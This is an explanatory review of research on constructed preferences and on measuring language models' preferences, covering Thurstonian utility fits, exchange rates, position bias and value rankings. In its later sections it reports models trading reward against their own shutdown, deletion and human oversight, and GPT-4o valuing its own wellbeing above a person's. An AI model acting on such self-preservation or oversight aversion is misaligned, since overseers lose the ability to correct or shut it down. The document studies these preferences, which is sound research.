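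Psychologists call these two conditions separate and joint evaluation, and call a feature *evaluable* if people can judge it without a comparison. People who see an option on its own judge it mainly by its evaluable features. When they see it beside another option, they can compare the other features too, so those features gain weight. If the two kinds of feature favour different options, their preference can reverse.

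Someone who believes in stored rankings could say that the voters always wanted more jobs and learned from the comparison what a large number looks like. That explanation is harder to apply to a study by Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff, who asked people what they would pay for small and large quantities of household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. Some people priced only one quantity, while others priced both. Both groups would pay more for the larger quantity, but the difference in price was 2.5 times as large among people who priced both. Ignorance of the product is an unlikely cause, because everyone knows how much use they get from a roll of toilet paper.

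### Coherent arbitrariness

If comparisons have this much influence, a person's answers could fit together well even though nothing fixes their overall level. Ariely and colleagues set out to produce such a pattern. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. A random device decided whether a real sale would go ahead, and on which of the two answers, so the answers had consequences. Some of the average prices were as follows:

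| Social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers would pay more for the trackball than students with the lowest numbers would pay for the keyboard. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. An irrelevant number (the anchor) sets the level of the valuations, and later valuations are orderly relative to the first.

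They explain it by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact one. Suppose a student would accept any price between 5 and 30 dollars for the average wine and between 10 and 50 for the rare wine. Her social security number ends in 25, so she has to decide whether to buy the average wine for 25 dollars. Because that price is inside her range, her preferences don't determine the answer, but she has to give one and says yes. This arbitrary decision constrains all her later ones, because the average wine is now worth at least 25 dollars to her and the rare wine must be worth more.

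Ignorance about the products could also explain these results, so in the next experiments people priced an unpleasant noise they had already heard. Among 132 participants at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, some first considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. The lowest payment they later said they would accept averaged 40 cents in the first group and 60 cents in the second. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, and the gap between their prices had not narrowed after nine rounds.

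The arbitrariness extends beyond money. In another experiment, people chose between listening to the noise for various lengths of time and drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. To avoid the drink, they would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise if their first question had mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three minutes.

These results matter for anyone who infers preferences from consistent answers. An economist who saw only one participant's prices for the noise would find a neat relationship between duration and payment. A utility function fitted to those prices could predict what the participant would charge for other durations, even though a number from the experimenter had set the whole scale. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's earlier result that even consumers who buy at random within their budgets will, as a group, buy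 less of a good when its price rises.

People's judgments in these experiments were not entirely arbitrary. In one of the noise experiments, participants whose anchor came from their social security number also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering they had bought spoiled milk. Those with high numbers demanded more money for the noise than those with low numbers, $5.76 against $3.55, but did not rank it differently. They seem to have known roughly how annoying the noise was without knowing what that was worth in dollars. This again fits the moderate version of the theory better than the strong one.

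Later studies have also found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and found a moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early reports. A threefold difference in price is therefore not typical. Still, the experiments with large effects show that consistent answers don't rule out an arbitrary scale.

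### Plott and the discovery of preferences

Charles Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to get rid of preference reversals, proposed a different explanation in 1996. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have consistent underlying preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Their first answers to an unfamiliar task are impulsive and partly random. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, their answers come to reflect what they want. On this view, psychologists had mostly studied people who lacked this experience.

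The best evidence for Plott came from the market experiments in which feedback and penalties eliminated reversals. Slovic credits these to the economists Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994). Reversals had continued under weaker measures, when people could trade bets with one another and even when experimenters used inconsistent participants as money pumps.

But a penalty for inconsistency teaches people to be consistent, which they can do without discovering what they prefer. Someone who chooses the likely win but puts a higher price on the long shot can escape the penalty by lowering that price or by choosing the long shot. Either change removes the reversal, and the penalty doesn't indicate which answer was right. Cox and Grether also found that people in their auctions adjusted their bids toward the market price, so some of the consistency may have come from the influence of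 other bidders.

Ariely and colleagues examined this possibility by auctioning the unpleasant noise to 53 students in groups of six to eight. The three lowest bidders in each round had to listen, and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Half of the groups first considered a payment of 10 cents, and half a payment of one dollar. For a 60-second noise, bids averaged 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the one-dollar groups. Over nine rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the 10-cent and one-dollar groups didn't narrow, so trading led students to agree on a price that still depended on an arbitrary anchor.

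Plott's supporters could fairly object that nine rounds are few and that the auction had no penalties. The experiment refutes the idea that any market will uncover people's true valuations, but a longer or stricter market might do better.

Hoeffler and Ariely agree with Plott that preferences settle down with experience. In their first study, 84 students encountered annoying sounds that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. Some students only read descriptions of the sounds, some listened to them, and others chose between them, with either an obvious best option or a real trade-off. Everyone then compared ten new sounds in all 45 possible pairs. Preferences stabilised fastest among students who had faced real trade-offs, and later studies found that making choices and repeating them also helped.

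Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that consumers construct their preferences in an unfamiliar domain and rely on stable ones once they know it. They and Plott therefore expect much the same behaviour from an experienced person. But Plott thinks the stable preference was there all along, while constructivists think a different early experience might have led to a different preference.

### Simonson and inherent preferences

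In 2008 Itamar Simonson, who had helped discover several of the effects that made the constructed-preference view popular, argued that his colleagues had overstated it. In Kivetz and colleagues' account of his case, researchers had designed their experiments to make construction as likely as possible, then drawn conclusions about decisions in general. They had also concentrated on immediate effects and on the moment of choice, though people may have more stable preferences while using a product than while choosing one. Simonson's own example was a pillow he liked immediately. He thought his liking for it had lain dormant, and he called such stable tendencies *inherent preferences*.

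Kivetz and colleagues add that the standard evidence for construction presupposes some prior preferences. In the decoy effect, for example, a shopper is torn between a cheap camera and a more expensive one that takes sharper pictures. Adding a third camera, which costs slightly more than the second and takes slightly worse pictures, makes the shopper more likely to choose the second. This works only if the shopper already prefers lower prices and sharper pictures, because otherwise the third camera would not look worse than the second.

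A formula from Tversky and Simonson, which Kivetz and colleagues reproduce, makes room for both kinds of preference:

$$V(x, S) = v(x) + \theta \, g(x, S)$$

Here $v(x)$ is the value of option $x$ regardless of context, $g(x, S)$ is the value it gains or loses from being in the set of options $S$, and $\theta$ is the weight given to context. If $\theta$ is zero, the person follows a stored ranking. The larger $\theta$ is, the more the choice depends on the other options.

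Bettman, Luce and Payne replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argue that earlier work had already dealt with stable preferences, and that stable preferences are compatible with construction. They point out that context can affect how much people enjoy an experience as well as how much they expect to enjoy it, so it may also shape preferences during use. They also complain that Simonson never made clear what "inherent" means.

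Kivetz and colleagues concede much of this last point. They admit that it is currently hard to test whether a choice came from an inherent or a constructed preference, and suggest talking about dispositions instead. A child who has never eaten chocolate may have a disposition to like sweet things, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. Simonson could call this preference inherent, while a constructivist could say the child formed it on the spot from a liking for sweetness. Both descriptions fit the same child, and the two would disagree only if one of them thought that serving the food differently could have reversed the preference.

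The persistence of a preference doesn't settle the matter either, because people may keep preferences they once constructed. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reports two experiments in which a decoy changed how much weight people gave to the features of the options, and people used the new weights again in a later choice. This result also limits what we can conclude from the job studies, where the constructed part of a preference faded within minutes.

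### How to tell construction from a biased reading

Suppose that people do have a stored ranking but report it badly. In symbols, the answer that method $m$ produces for option $x$ would be

$$y_m(x) = r(x) + b_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $r(x)$ is the stored value, $b_m(x)$ is the bias of the method, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that averages out to zero. On the constructed-preference view, there is no single $r$ behind the answers to different methods. Three kinds of observation bear on which account is right.

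Systematic shifts, such as the one-sided reversals of 1971, count against random noise. But a bias can also produce shifts in one direction, and because the equation allows any bias, a researcher can fit any set of answers by inventing an $r$ and attributing the rest to $b_m$. To make the idea testable, the researcher has to specify the bias in advance, for instance by estimating from one set of bets how far people overweight money when they name prices. The case for a stored ranking gets stronger if the same correction also makes prices and choices agree for new bets, and weaker if every new method or set of bets needs its own correction.

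Another test is whether groups given different anchors converge after practice or reflection. If people are gradually uncovering a stored ranking, the groups should end up giving similar answers. If people build a ranking and then stick to it, each group may become consistent but still differ from the others, as happened in the noise auctions. A fair test has to avoid feedback that pushes everyone toward the same answer. Even then, convergence would leave some doubt, because people may converge on whatever argument most of them find persuasive.

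The most direct evidence of the ranking would be a measurement, made before the question and by other means, that predicts the answers to many different questions. The rankings of annoyances come close, since the anchors that changed prices didn't change these rankings. Researchers can also look for evidence of construction. Slovic describes a study in which Schkade and Johnson recorded what people looked at on a computer screen while they evaluated bets. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when naming prices than when choosing, whereas those who didn't reverse showed little difference. The people who reversed apparently used different information in each task, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had supposed in 1971.

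The ratings that students gave before seeing any job offers are another candidate, because they predicted the students' choices and the students later returned to them. But these ratings were also answers to questions, and a student with no stored opinion of cubicles could have formed the same opinion twice, a week apart, by thinking of the same things each time.

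## 2023 to 2025: from unstable questionnaires to fitted utility functions

When researchers began measuring the opinions and values of language models in 2023, they mostly used questionnaires written for people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions from Pew opinion surveys and scored how closely their answers matched the public's. Shuffling the answer options lowered every model's score slightly but didn't change the models' ranking or which groups of people they tended to resemble.

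Other results depended more on the format. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) describes experiments in which a GPT model replaced the participants in published psychology studies. On some questions, almost every run gave the same answer. When the experimenters reversed the order of the options, only two-thirds of these near-unanimous answers held. One that held was for a choice between cash and a kiss from a favourite film star, where all 520 runs chose the kiss in either order.

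A survey question can also have many versions. The four answers to "How important is religion in your life?" can run from "very important" to "not at all important" or the other way round, and the model can be asked to reply with an answer's number or its full text. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) varied both the order of the answers and the form of the reply. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale's length.

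Researchers can average out such effects by presenting the answers in many orders. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) did this to separate a leaning toward an answer, such as "female", from a leaning toward a label, such as "A". But a question with six answers has 720 possible orders, whereas a choice between two options has only two. Pairs also avoid the need to interpret ratings such as "rather important", and researchers can check whether a model's choices across different pairs fit one ranking.

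### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used pairs to look for such a ranking. They released the paper in February and revised it later that year for the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Its main experiments cover 23 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o.

The researchers assembled 500 outcomes, each described in a short text. Some were personal ("You receive a kayak"), some affected the whole world ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%"), and some concerned AI ("A selection of AIs are granted citizenship in Japan"). Each prompt presented two outcomes as observations about the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to reply with only "A" or "B". At temperature 1, it answered each question ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other, and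 the researchers pooled the 20 answers.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them for fitting, about 7%, which still meant some 179,000 answers from each model. They chose the pairs in stages:

1. They started with a random set in which every outcome appeared in two pairs, and fitted a first set of utilities.
2. They added a batch of 500 pairs, favouring outcomes that had close utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far.
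3. They fitted the utilities again and repeated the second step until they had enough pairs.

This saves effort because the researchers learn little from a choice they could have guessed, such as one between a kayak and an asteroid strike. They tested the result on other pairs, drawn at random.

### The Thurstonian model

The method of fitting goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, whose "law of comparative judgment" dates from 1927, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) notes. A Thurstonian model assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one judgment to the next. For outcome $i$, it follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. In each comparison, both outcomes get a random draw from their own curves, and the higher draw wins. The difference between two such draws also follows a bell curve, so the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

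$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1 and a coffee mug has a mean utility of 0, both with a variance of 1. The difference in means divided by the square root of the summed variances is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and $\Phi(0.71)$ is about 0.76, so the language model should choose the kayak 76% of the time. If both variances were 4, the prediction would fall to 64%. A computer adjusts the means and variances (1,000 numbers for 500 outcomes) until the predicted percentages are close to the observed ones.

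The formula imposes a ranking, because it predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will win more than half the time. If a model's choices form cycles, the fit gets worse. The fitted utilities are on an interval scale, so they have no natural zero or unit.

### How good the fits were

Mazeika and colleagues judged each fitted utility function by how often it predicted the language model's majority choice on pairs left out of the fitting. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of function to random answers.

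| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choices predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Sampled triples that form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

Confidence here is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome. It exceeds 50% even for random answers because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly in half.

GPT-4o's answers are clearly not random, but a score of 92% is easier to reach than it sounds because many randomly drawn pairs are easy. If a model had a perfect ranking of the 500 outcomes, a forecaster could score about 92% knowing only which sixth of the ranking each outcome belonged to. The forecaster would be right about every pair from different sixths and would guess the rest. The figure is therefore consistent with a model that reliably tells good outcomes from bad ones but has no settled order among similar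 ones. It also measures only the direction of each choice, so it can't confirm the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

Utility functions fitted larger models better. Across the models, their accuracy on these choices correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. More capable models were also more confident and produced fewer preference cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. But small models may simply understand the questions less well or follow the instructions less reliably, which would make their answers noisier whatever preferences they had.

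Three further tests went beyond simple pairs:

- *Gambles.* The researchers fitted utilities to gambles, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, and compared them with the average utility of the possible results. The gap shrank in more capable models, as expected utility theory requires. It also shrank when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to judge, say, how likely each candidate was to win an election.
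- *Means and ends.* In 20 small scenarios, larger models tended to value a state according to where it was likely to lead. For example, working hard for a promotion was valuable because it often led to one. With implausible probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the pattern disappeared.
- *Free answers.* Models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

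*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether the remaining inconsistency is just noise, using a stricter requirement than the absence of cycles. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The paper calculated how far choices could depart from this rule under any model that adds random noise to one set of utilities. The actual departures were significantly larger for every combination of language model and dataset, and several rankings predicted the choices better than one. A Thurstonian model can therefore predict most of a language model's choices correctly even if they don't come from a single noisy ranking.

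### Robustness checks and internal probes

Mazeika and colleagues presented the same question to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in different ways to check whether the models' utilities stayed similar. They translated it into six other languages, added typos, altered the capitals and punctuation, and reworded "Which option do you prefer?" They also replaced the labels A and B with others such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the question after long records of unrelated software work. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, and the correlation stayed above 0.99 when the researchers changed the temperature.

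These results rule out the worst instability of the early questionnaires, at least for these two models. But a correlation doesn't measure overall scale, and it can stay high across 500 outcomes even if a few comparisons change a lot. The checks also used only the model's usual persona. When the researchers told a model to answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce quite different rankings, each of which might be orderly.

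The researchers also looked for a representation of the utilities inside open models. They gave a model one outcome at a time and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's utility in the Thurstonian model. The probe predicted choices little better than chance in a Llama model with about a billion weights, but in larger models its accuracy approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the choices.

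This is better evidence for a stored ranking than the fit alone, because the model processed each outcome on its own. If the preference arose only from the comparison, the activations for a single outcome should not predict which of two the model would choose. But a probe can detect anything that correlates with the choices, such as how cheerful a description sounds, even if the model doesn't use it to choose. Larger models also have more activations for a probe to draw on. To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the choices change, as some later studies did.

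### How to compute an exchange rate

The most alarming claims in *Utility Engineering* concern exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan, and roughly 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. They also report that the model valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The simplest way to get an exchange rate is to divide one utility by another, but the result depends on where researchers put the zero, as it did for coffee and tea. Even with a fixed zero, the rate is unreliable when a utility is close to zero, because a small error can change it a lot. Suppose "nothing changes" has a utility of 0, a new horse has 2 and a coffee mug has 0.1, so the horse is worth 20 mugs. If the estimate for the mug could be 0.05 too high or too low, the horse might be worth anything from 13 to 40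 mugs. If the estimate fell just below zero, the rate would be negative.

Mazeika and colleagues used a different method that avoids dividing utilities. They asked about different quantities of each good, such as various numbers of people from one country being saved, and drew a curve through the fitted utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the quantity of good $X$, and $a_X$ and $b_X$ are constants estimated for that good. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The researchers left out goods for which the curve fitted badly. For the rest, they looked for quantities of two goods that had the same utility. If the curves for $X$ and $Y$ have the same slope $a$, this happens when

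$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = \exp\left(\frac{b_Y - b_X}{a}\right)$$

Adding a constant to every utility leaves this ratio unchanged, so the zero of the utility scale no longer matters. But the exponential makes the rate sensitive to small changes in the difference between $b_Y$ and $b_X$. With a slope of 0.5 and a difference of 1.15, one unit of $Y$ is worth 10 units of $X$. Changing the difference by 0.2 would move the rate to about 7 or 15. A rate of ten to one can also come from a fairly moderate tendency in the choices. If both outcomes have a variance of 1, a model with this rate would choose $Y$ over an equal quantity of $X$ only 79% of the time. If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on the quantities being compared.

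A remaining problem with the method is that each outcome is a piece of news, whose value depends on what the model already believes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts set no shared baseline, so a model that believed cancer was already cured might give a low utility to "cancer has been cured". They say that this caused little distortion in practice, but later experiments found that exchange rates can shift considerably with the wording and context of the question.

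### Position bias

A model has a position bias if it tends to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. Models picked the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the texts. In the median run, order decided the choice for 40% of the items.

Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over both orders. Suppose a model compares a kayak with a horse and picks the first option 95% of the time in one order and 90% in the other:

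| | Chooses the kayak | Chooses the horse |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak listed first | 95% | 5% |
| Horse listed first | 10% | 90% |
| Average | 52.5% | 47.5% |

The fit receives only the last row. With variances of 1, it would place the kayak about 0.09 above the horse, making them look almost equal. A model that ignored the order and chose the kayak 52.5% of the time would produce the same record, though its answers would look nearly random rather than like a firm habit.

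Critics of the paper take such cases as a sign that the habit outweighs any preference. The softmax formula lets us compare the two. At temperature 1, these percentages would arise if being listed first raised an answer's score relative to the other's by about 2.6, and being the kayak raised it by about 0.37, so position would count about seven times as much as the outcome.

The same calculation shows that averaging can hide a preference. Without the bonus for position, the model would choose the kayak 59% of the time, rather than the average of 52.5%. With a larger bonus, the average would move closer to 50%, whatever the model's preference.

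### Is a position habit a sign of indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues reply that order effects are how models express indifference. A model with no preference still has to answer "A" or "B", so it might always give the same letter. Averaging over both orders then gives 50%, which correctly represents indifference. They point out that order effects were rarer in larger models. In pairs where GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often favoured "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

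Their best example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o took the car over 1,000 dollars and took 10,000 dollars over the car, whichever order the options came in. With 3,000 dollars on offer, it answered "A" in both orders. GPT-4o clearly responded to the amount, and defaulted to "A" only when the amount was somewhere in between.

They also found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices on new pairs. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because averaging should improve predictions whenever a habit unrelated to the outcomes affects the answers, whether the habit expresses indifference or is just a bias.

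The example of the car has a similar weakness. If position always adds the same bonus to the score, it will decide the choice when two outcomes are close and make no visible difference when one is much better. Buchanan and Foster found this pattern, which both explanations predict, when models chose between portfolios. Position mattered mainly when the two options were close in utility.

Several tests could separate them, such as improving one option slightly. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and 3,000 dollars, it should choose 3,100 dollars over the car in both orders. The published example shows only that the switch to money comes somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000 dollars. Suppose the model still answered "A" in both orders at 3,100, 4,000 and 5,000 dollars, but consistently chose 5,000 dollars over 3,000. Those "A" answers could not all reflect ties, because the car can't be equal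 in value to both 3,000 and 5,000 dollars. The model might have a bias toward "A", or it might have no ranking of cars against money.

Another test is to allow a third answer, as *Mind the Gap* did with "Equal" and "Depends". If a repeated "A" for a pair means indifference, the model should choose "Equal" for that pair and keep its choices for the others.

A more direct test would use the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters. A constant bias should shift the scores by the same amount for every pair, including pairs with an obvious winner, where the shift is too small to change the answer. A habit that expresses indifference should appear only near ties. Researchers could estimate the shift by offering two identical outcomes, then check whether it predicts the order effects for other pairs. They would also need to list "B" before "A" in some prompts to see whether the model favours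 a letter or a place in the list.

The answer could differ between models. Even if Mazeika and colleagues are right about GPT-4o, the fitted utilities can't settle the question, because a 50% choice rate alone doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or strongly biased.

### A good fit tests only one way of asking

Mazeika and colleagues fitted and tested their utility functions on separate pairs of outcomes in the same format. Success on the test pairs shows that a model's answers to one kind of question agree with each other. Procedure invariance also requires that choosing, pricing and rating put the outcomes in the same order.

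In the gambling experiments of 1971, a student's prices for a set of bets couldn't form a cycle, because prices are numbers, and most people's choices were transitive too. Separate utility functions fitted to the prices and to the choices could each have predicted more answers of the same kind. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the reversals only by comparing the prices with the choices. A good fit also can't rule out coherent arbitrariness, in which an irrelevant cue sets the level of a whole series of orderly answers.

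The robustness checks changed the language, labels and surroundings of the question, but the model always had to choose between two outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) accordingly treats accuracy on held-out pairs as a sanity check. All 28 of its Thurstonian fits exceeded 85%, and it tested separately whether the utilities predicted behaviour. *Utility Engineering* comes closest to using a second procedure in its open questions. The model's answers matched the top-ranked outcome more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance when there are many options, but the fitted utilities still got a large minority of answers wrong.

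Mazeika and colleagues also note that GPT-4o, when asked directly, may deny valuing one country's people more than another's, even though its forced choices imply large differences. They interpret the forced choices as revealing its implicit values. But the two ways of asking give conflicting answers, and fitting a utility function to one of them doesn't show which to believe.

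## 2025 and 2026: the same preferences measured by different methods

In mid-2025, researchers began measuring language models' preferences with two or more methods and comparing the results. These comparisons test procedure invariance, some much more cleanly than others.

### General principles and concrete cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared what models say in general with what they choose in particular cases. They wrote 23 questions about principles and paired each with scenarios meant to call for the same principle. They call the general answers stated preferences and the choices in scenarios revealed preferences. The gap between them is

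$$D = |P(\text{principle} \mid \text{scenario}) - P(\text{principle})|$$

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases of the general question but follows it in only half the scenarios, the gap is 0.4. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because about 84% of its general answers were neutral.

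In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to avoid hitting five pedestrians, but not when swerving would hit two people. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, since a utilitarian would still swerve. But GPT-4.1 had only agreed to trade one life for five, and a model with stable preferences could accept that trade and reject two for five.

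The questions in other pairs differ more. GPT-4.1 said that people value looks over money when choosing a partner. It then picked the more attractive candidate when answering as "Peter" and the higher earner when answering as "Kate". Its first answer was a belief about people in general, so no choice of partner can contradict it. The switch between Peter and Kate is more interesting, because only the sexes and names had changed. GPT-4.1 explained Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention her sex.

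In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that these scenarios don't reveal preferences, because the model is only answering another hypothetical question with no consequences. In their own experiments, models had to carry out the task they chose. Procedure invariance can be tested without real stakes, but the questions must be equivalent. Many of Gu and colleagues' pairs are not, so their averages mix inconsistency with reasonable answers to different questions.

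### What a neutral answer means

*Mind the Gap* makes a tighter comparison, using 24 models and one list of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection. The researchers built a general ranking from each model's choices between pairs of values, and a second ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In the dilemmas, choosing an action counted as a win for the values behind it and a loss for those behind the other action. The researchers computed the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

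The result depended on whether models could decline to take sides:

| General questions | Dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "Equal" or "Depends" | Must choose | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "Equal" or "Depends" | May answer "Equal" or "Depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

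The researchers discarded neutral answers, which made up between 48% and 100% of answers to the general questions, before ranking the values. This removed comparisons on which a model showed no firm preference and improved the match between the two rankings, much as exam marks would improve if candidates could skip questions they were unsure of. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, some had few decisive answers left. Variants of Mistral-3-8B were neutral in nearly every dilemma. The correlations near zero therefore come mostly from a shortage of data and don't show that the two rankings conflict.

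When a model has no ranking of the two options, "it depends / I cannot decide" is the accurate answer. Discarding neutral answers treats them as missing data, but on the constructed-preference view, they may be the most informative answers in the experiment.

Neutral answers are hard to interpret, though. Someone with a complete ranking of concrete outcomes could still say that the choice between privacy and protection depends on the case, because the general question leaves out the facts. "Depends" is stronger evidence against a complete ranking when a dilemma supplies most of those facts. Training may also produce neutral answers. Claude did take sides in Gu and colleagues' concrete scenarios, so they suspect its developers taught it to avoid committing to principles. The option to abstain also had very different effects on different model families. Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal" about 70%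 of the time, while Llama models mostly went on choosing. Some of that difference probably comes from answering habits that have little to do with values.

The researchers also wrote each model's general ranking into its system prompt and told it to apply that order strictly in the dilemmas. This didn't reliably improve the match, and made it worse for Claude models. Another language model had labeled the values each action served, and the tested models may have interpreted the actions differently. If a model can't reproduce a ranking given in its prompt, a poor match without that prompt is weak evidence that it has no ranking.

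### Points against penalties

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs rather than general principles. A model plays a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt tells it to maximise its points, but adds that picking 3 will also bring a penalty, such as a period of shutdown. The penalty ranges from 0 (no shutdown) to 10 (the longest shutdown imaginable). In other versions the penalty is deletion, less computing power, restricted capabilities or human oversight, and one version instead offers free time for picking 2.

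A model that dislikes shutdown but also wants points should pick 3 at low levels and stop at some higher level. To find that level, Mikaelson and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\log \frac{P(\text{picks 3})}{1 - P(\text{picks 3})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 r$$

where $r$ is the level of the cost. The model is equally likely to take or refuse the points at $r = -\beta_0/\beta_1$. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and deletion, this switching point was 4.5. The model took the points when the chance of deletion was 40% and refused them when it was 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 switched at 0.5, so it gave up the points for any chance of deletion at all.

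Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models on six outcomes, making 48 combinations, with 50 answers at each of the 11 levels. They found coherent preferences in 5 combinations (10.4%), where the answers changed substantially, either smoothly or in one clean switch. They classed 17 as weak and found no trade-off in the other 26 (54.2%).

These categories understate how much order there was. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the model's answers didn't change between level 0 and level 10. A model that ranks points above everything else on offer would answer this way, and the prompt instructed it to maximise points. The "weak" group also contains some large effects. GPT-4o's answers about deletion went from one extreme to the other, but not steadily. A pattern counted as coherent only if the share of answers never moved backwards from one level to the next, which is a strict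 test with only 50 answers per level. If the true shares at two neighbouring levels are 60% and 55%, the observed shares will be in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time.

In a second version, Mikaelson and colleagues added a sentence saying that this was the final round. A model that avoids shutdown only to keep earning points should then stop avoiding it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed. GPT-5's aversion to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but the slope only moved from −0.20 to −0.16, and this version had 10 answers per level instead of 50. Oddly, GPT-4o would accept only about half as much human oversight for the same reward (its switching point fell from 7.3 to 3.8), although oversight after the last round can't reduce its points.

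### One list of outcomes, five instruments

Mazeika and colleagues had reported coherent preferences in large models, but Mikaelson and colleagues found few. The two groups used different methods, outcomes and models, so nobody could tell what caused the disagreement. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) added another set of outcomes and another method, which combined verbal reports with behavioural tests.

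Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the outcomes and the models fixed and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes all concern the model itself, among them shutdown, deletion of its weights, repetitive work, criticism, and losing its memory between conversations. Eight models from eight developers answered five kinds of question:

- a forced choice between two described states, in Mazeika and colleagues' wording;
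- the points game, with the cost graded in numbers as in *Beyond Mimicry*;
- a points game with the cost graded in words;
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another;
- a request to predict which of two states it was about to choose.

With five repeats of everything, this produced 11,400 scored answers. Utilities, switching points and exchange rates have different units, so Hung standardised the scores, giving each model's results on each instrument the same average and the same spread. An analysis of variance then divided the differences between scores by source:

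| Source | Variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.188 | All models favour some outcomes, on every instrument |
| Instrument and outcome | 0.312 | An instrument moves an outcome up or down for every model |
| Model and outcome | 0.028 | A model differs from the others in the same way on every instrument |
| Model, instrument and outcome | 0.196 | A model differs from the others, but only on some instruments |
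| Repeats | 0.328 | The same prompt gets different answers |

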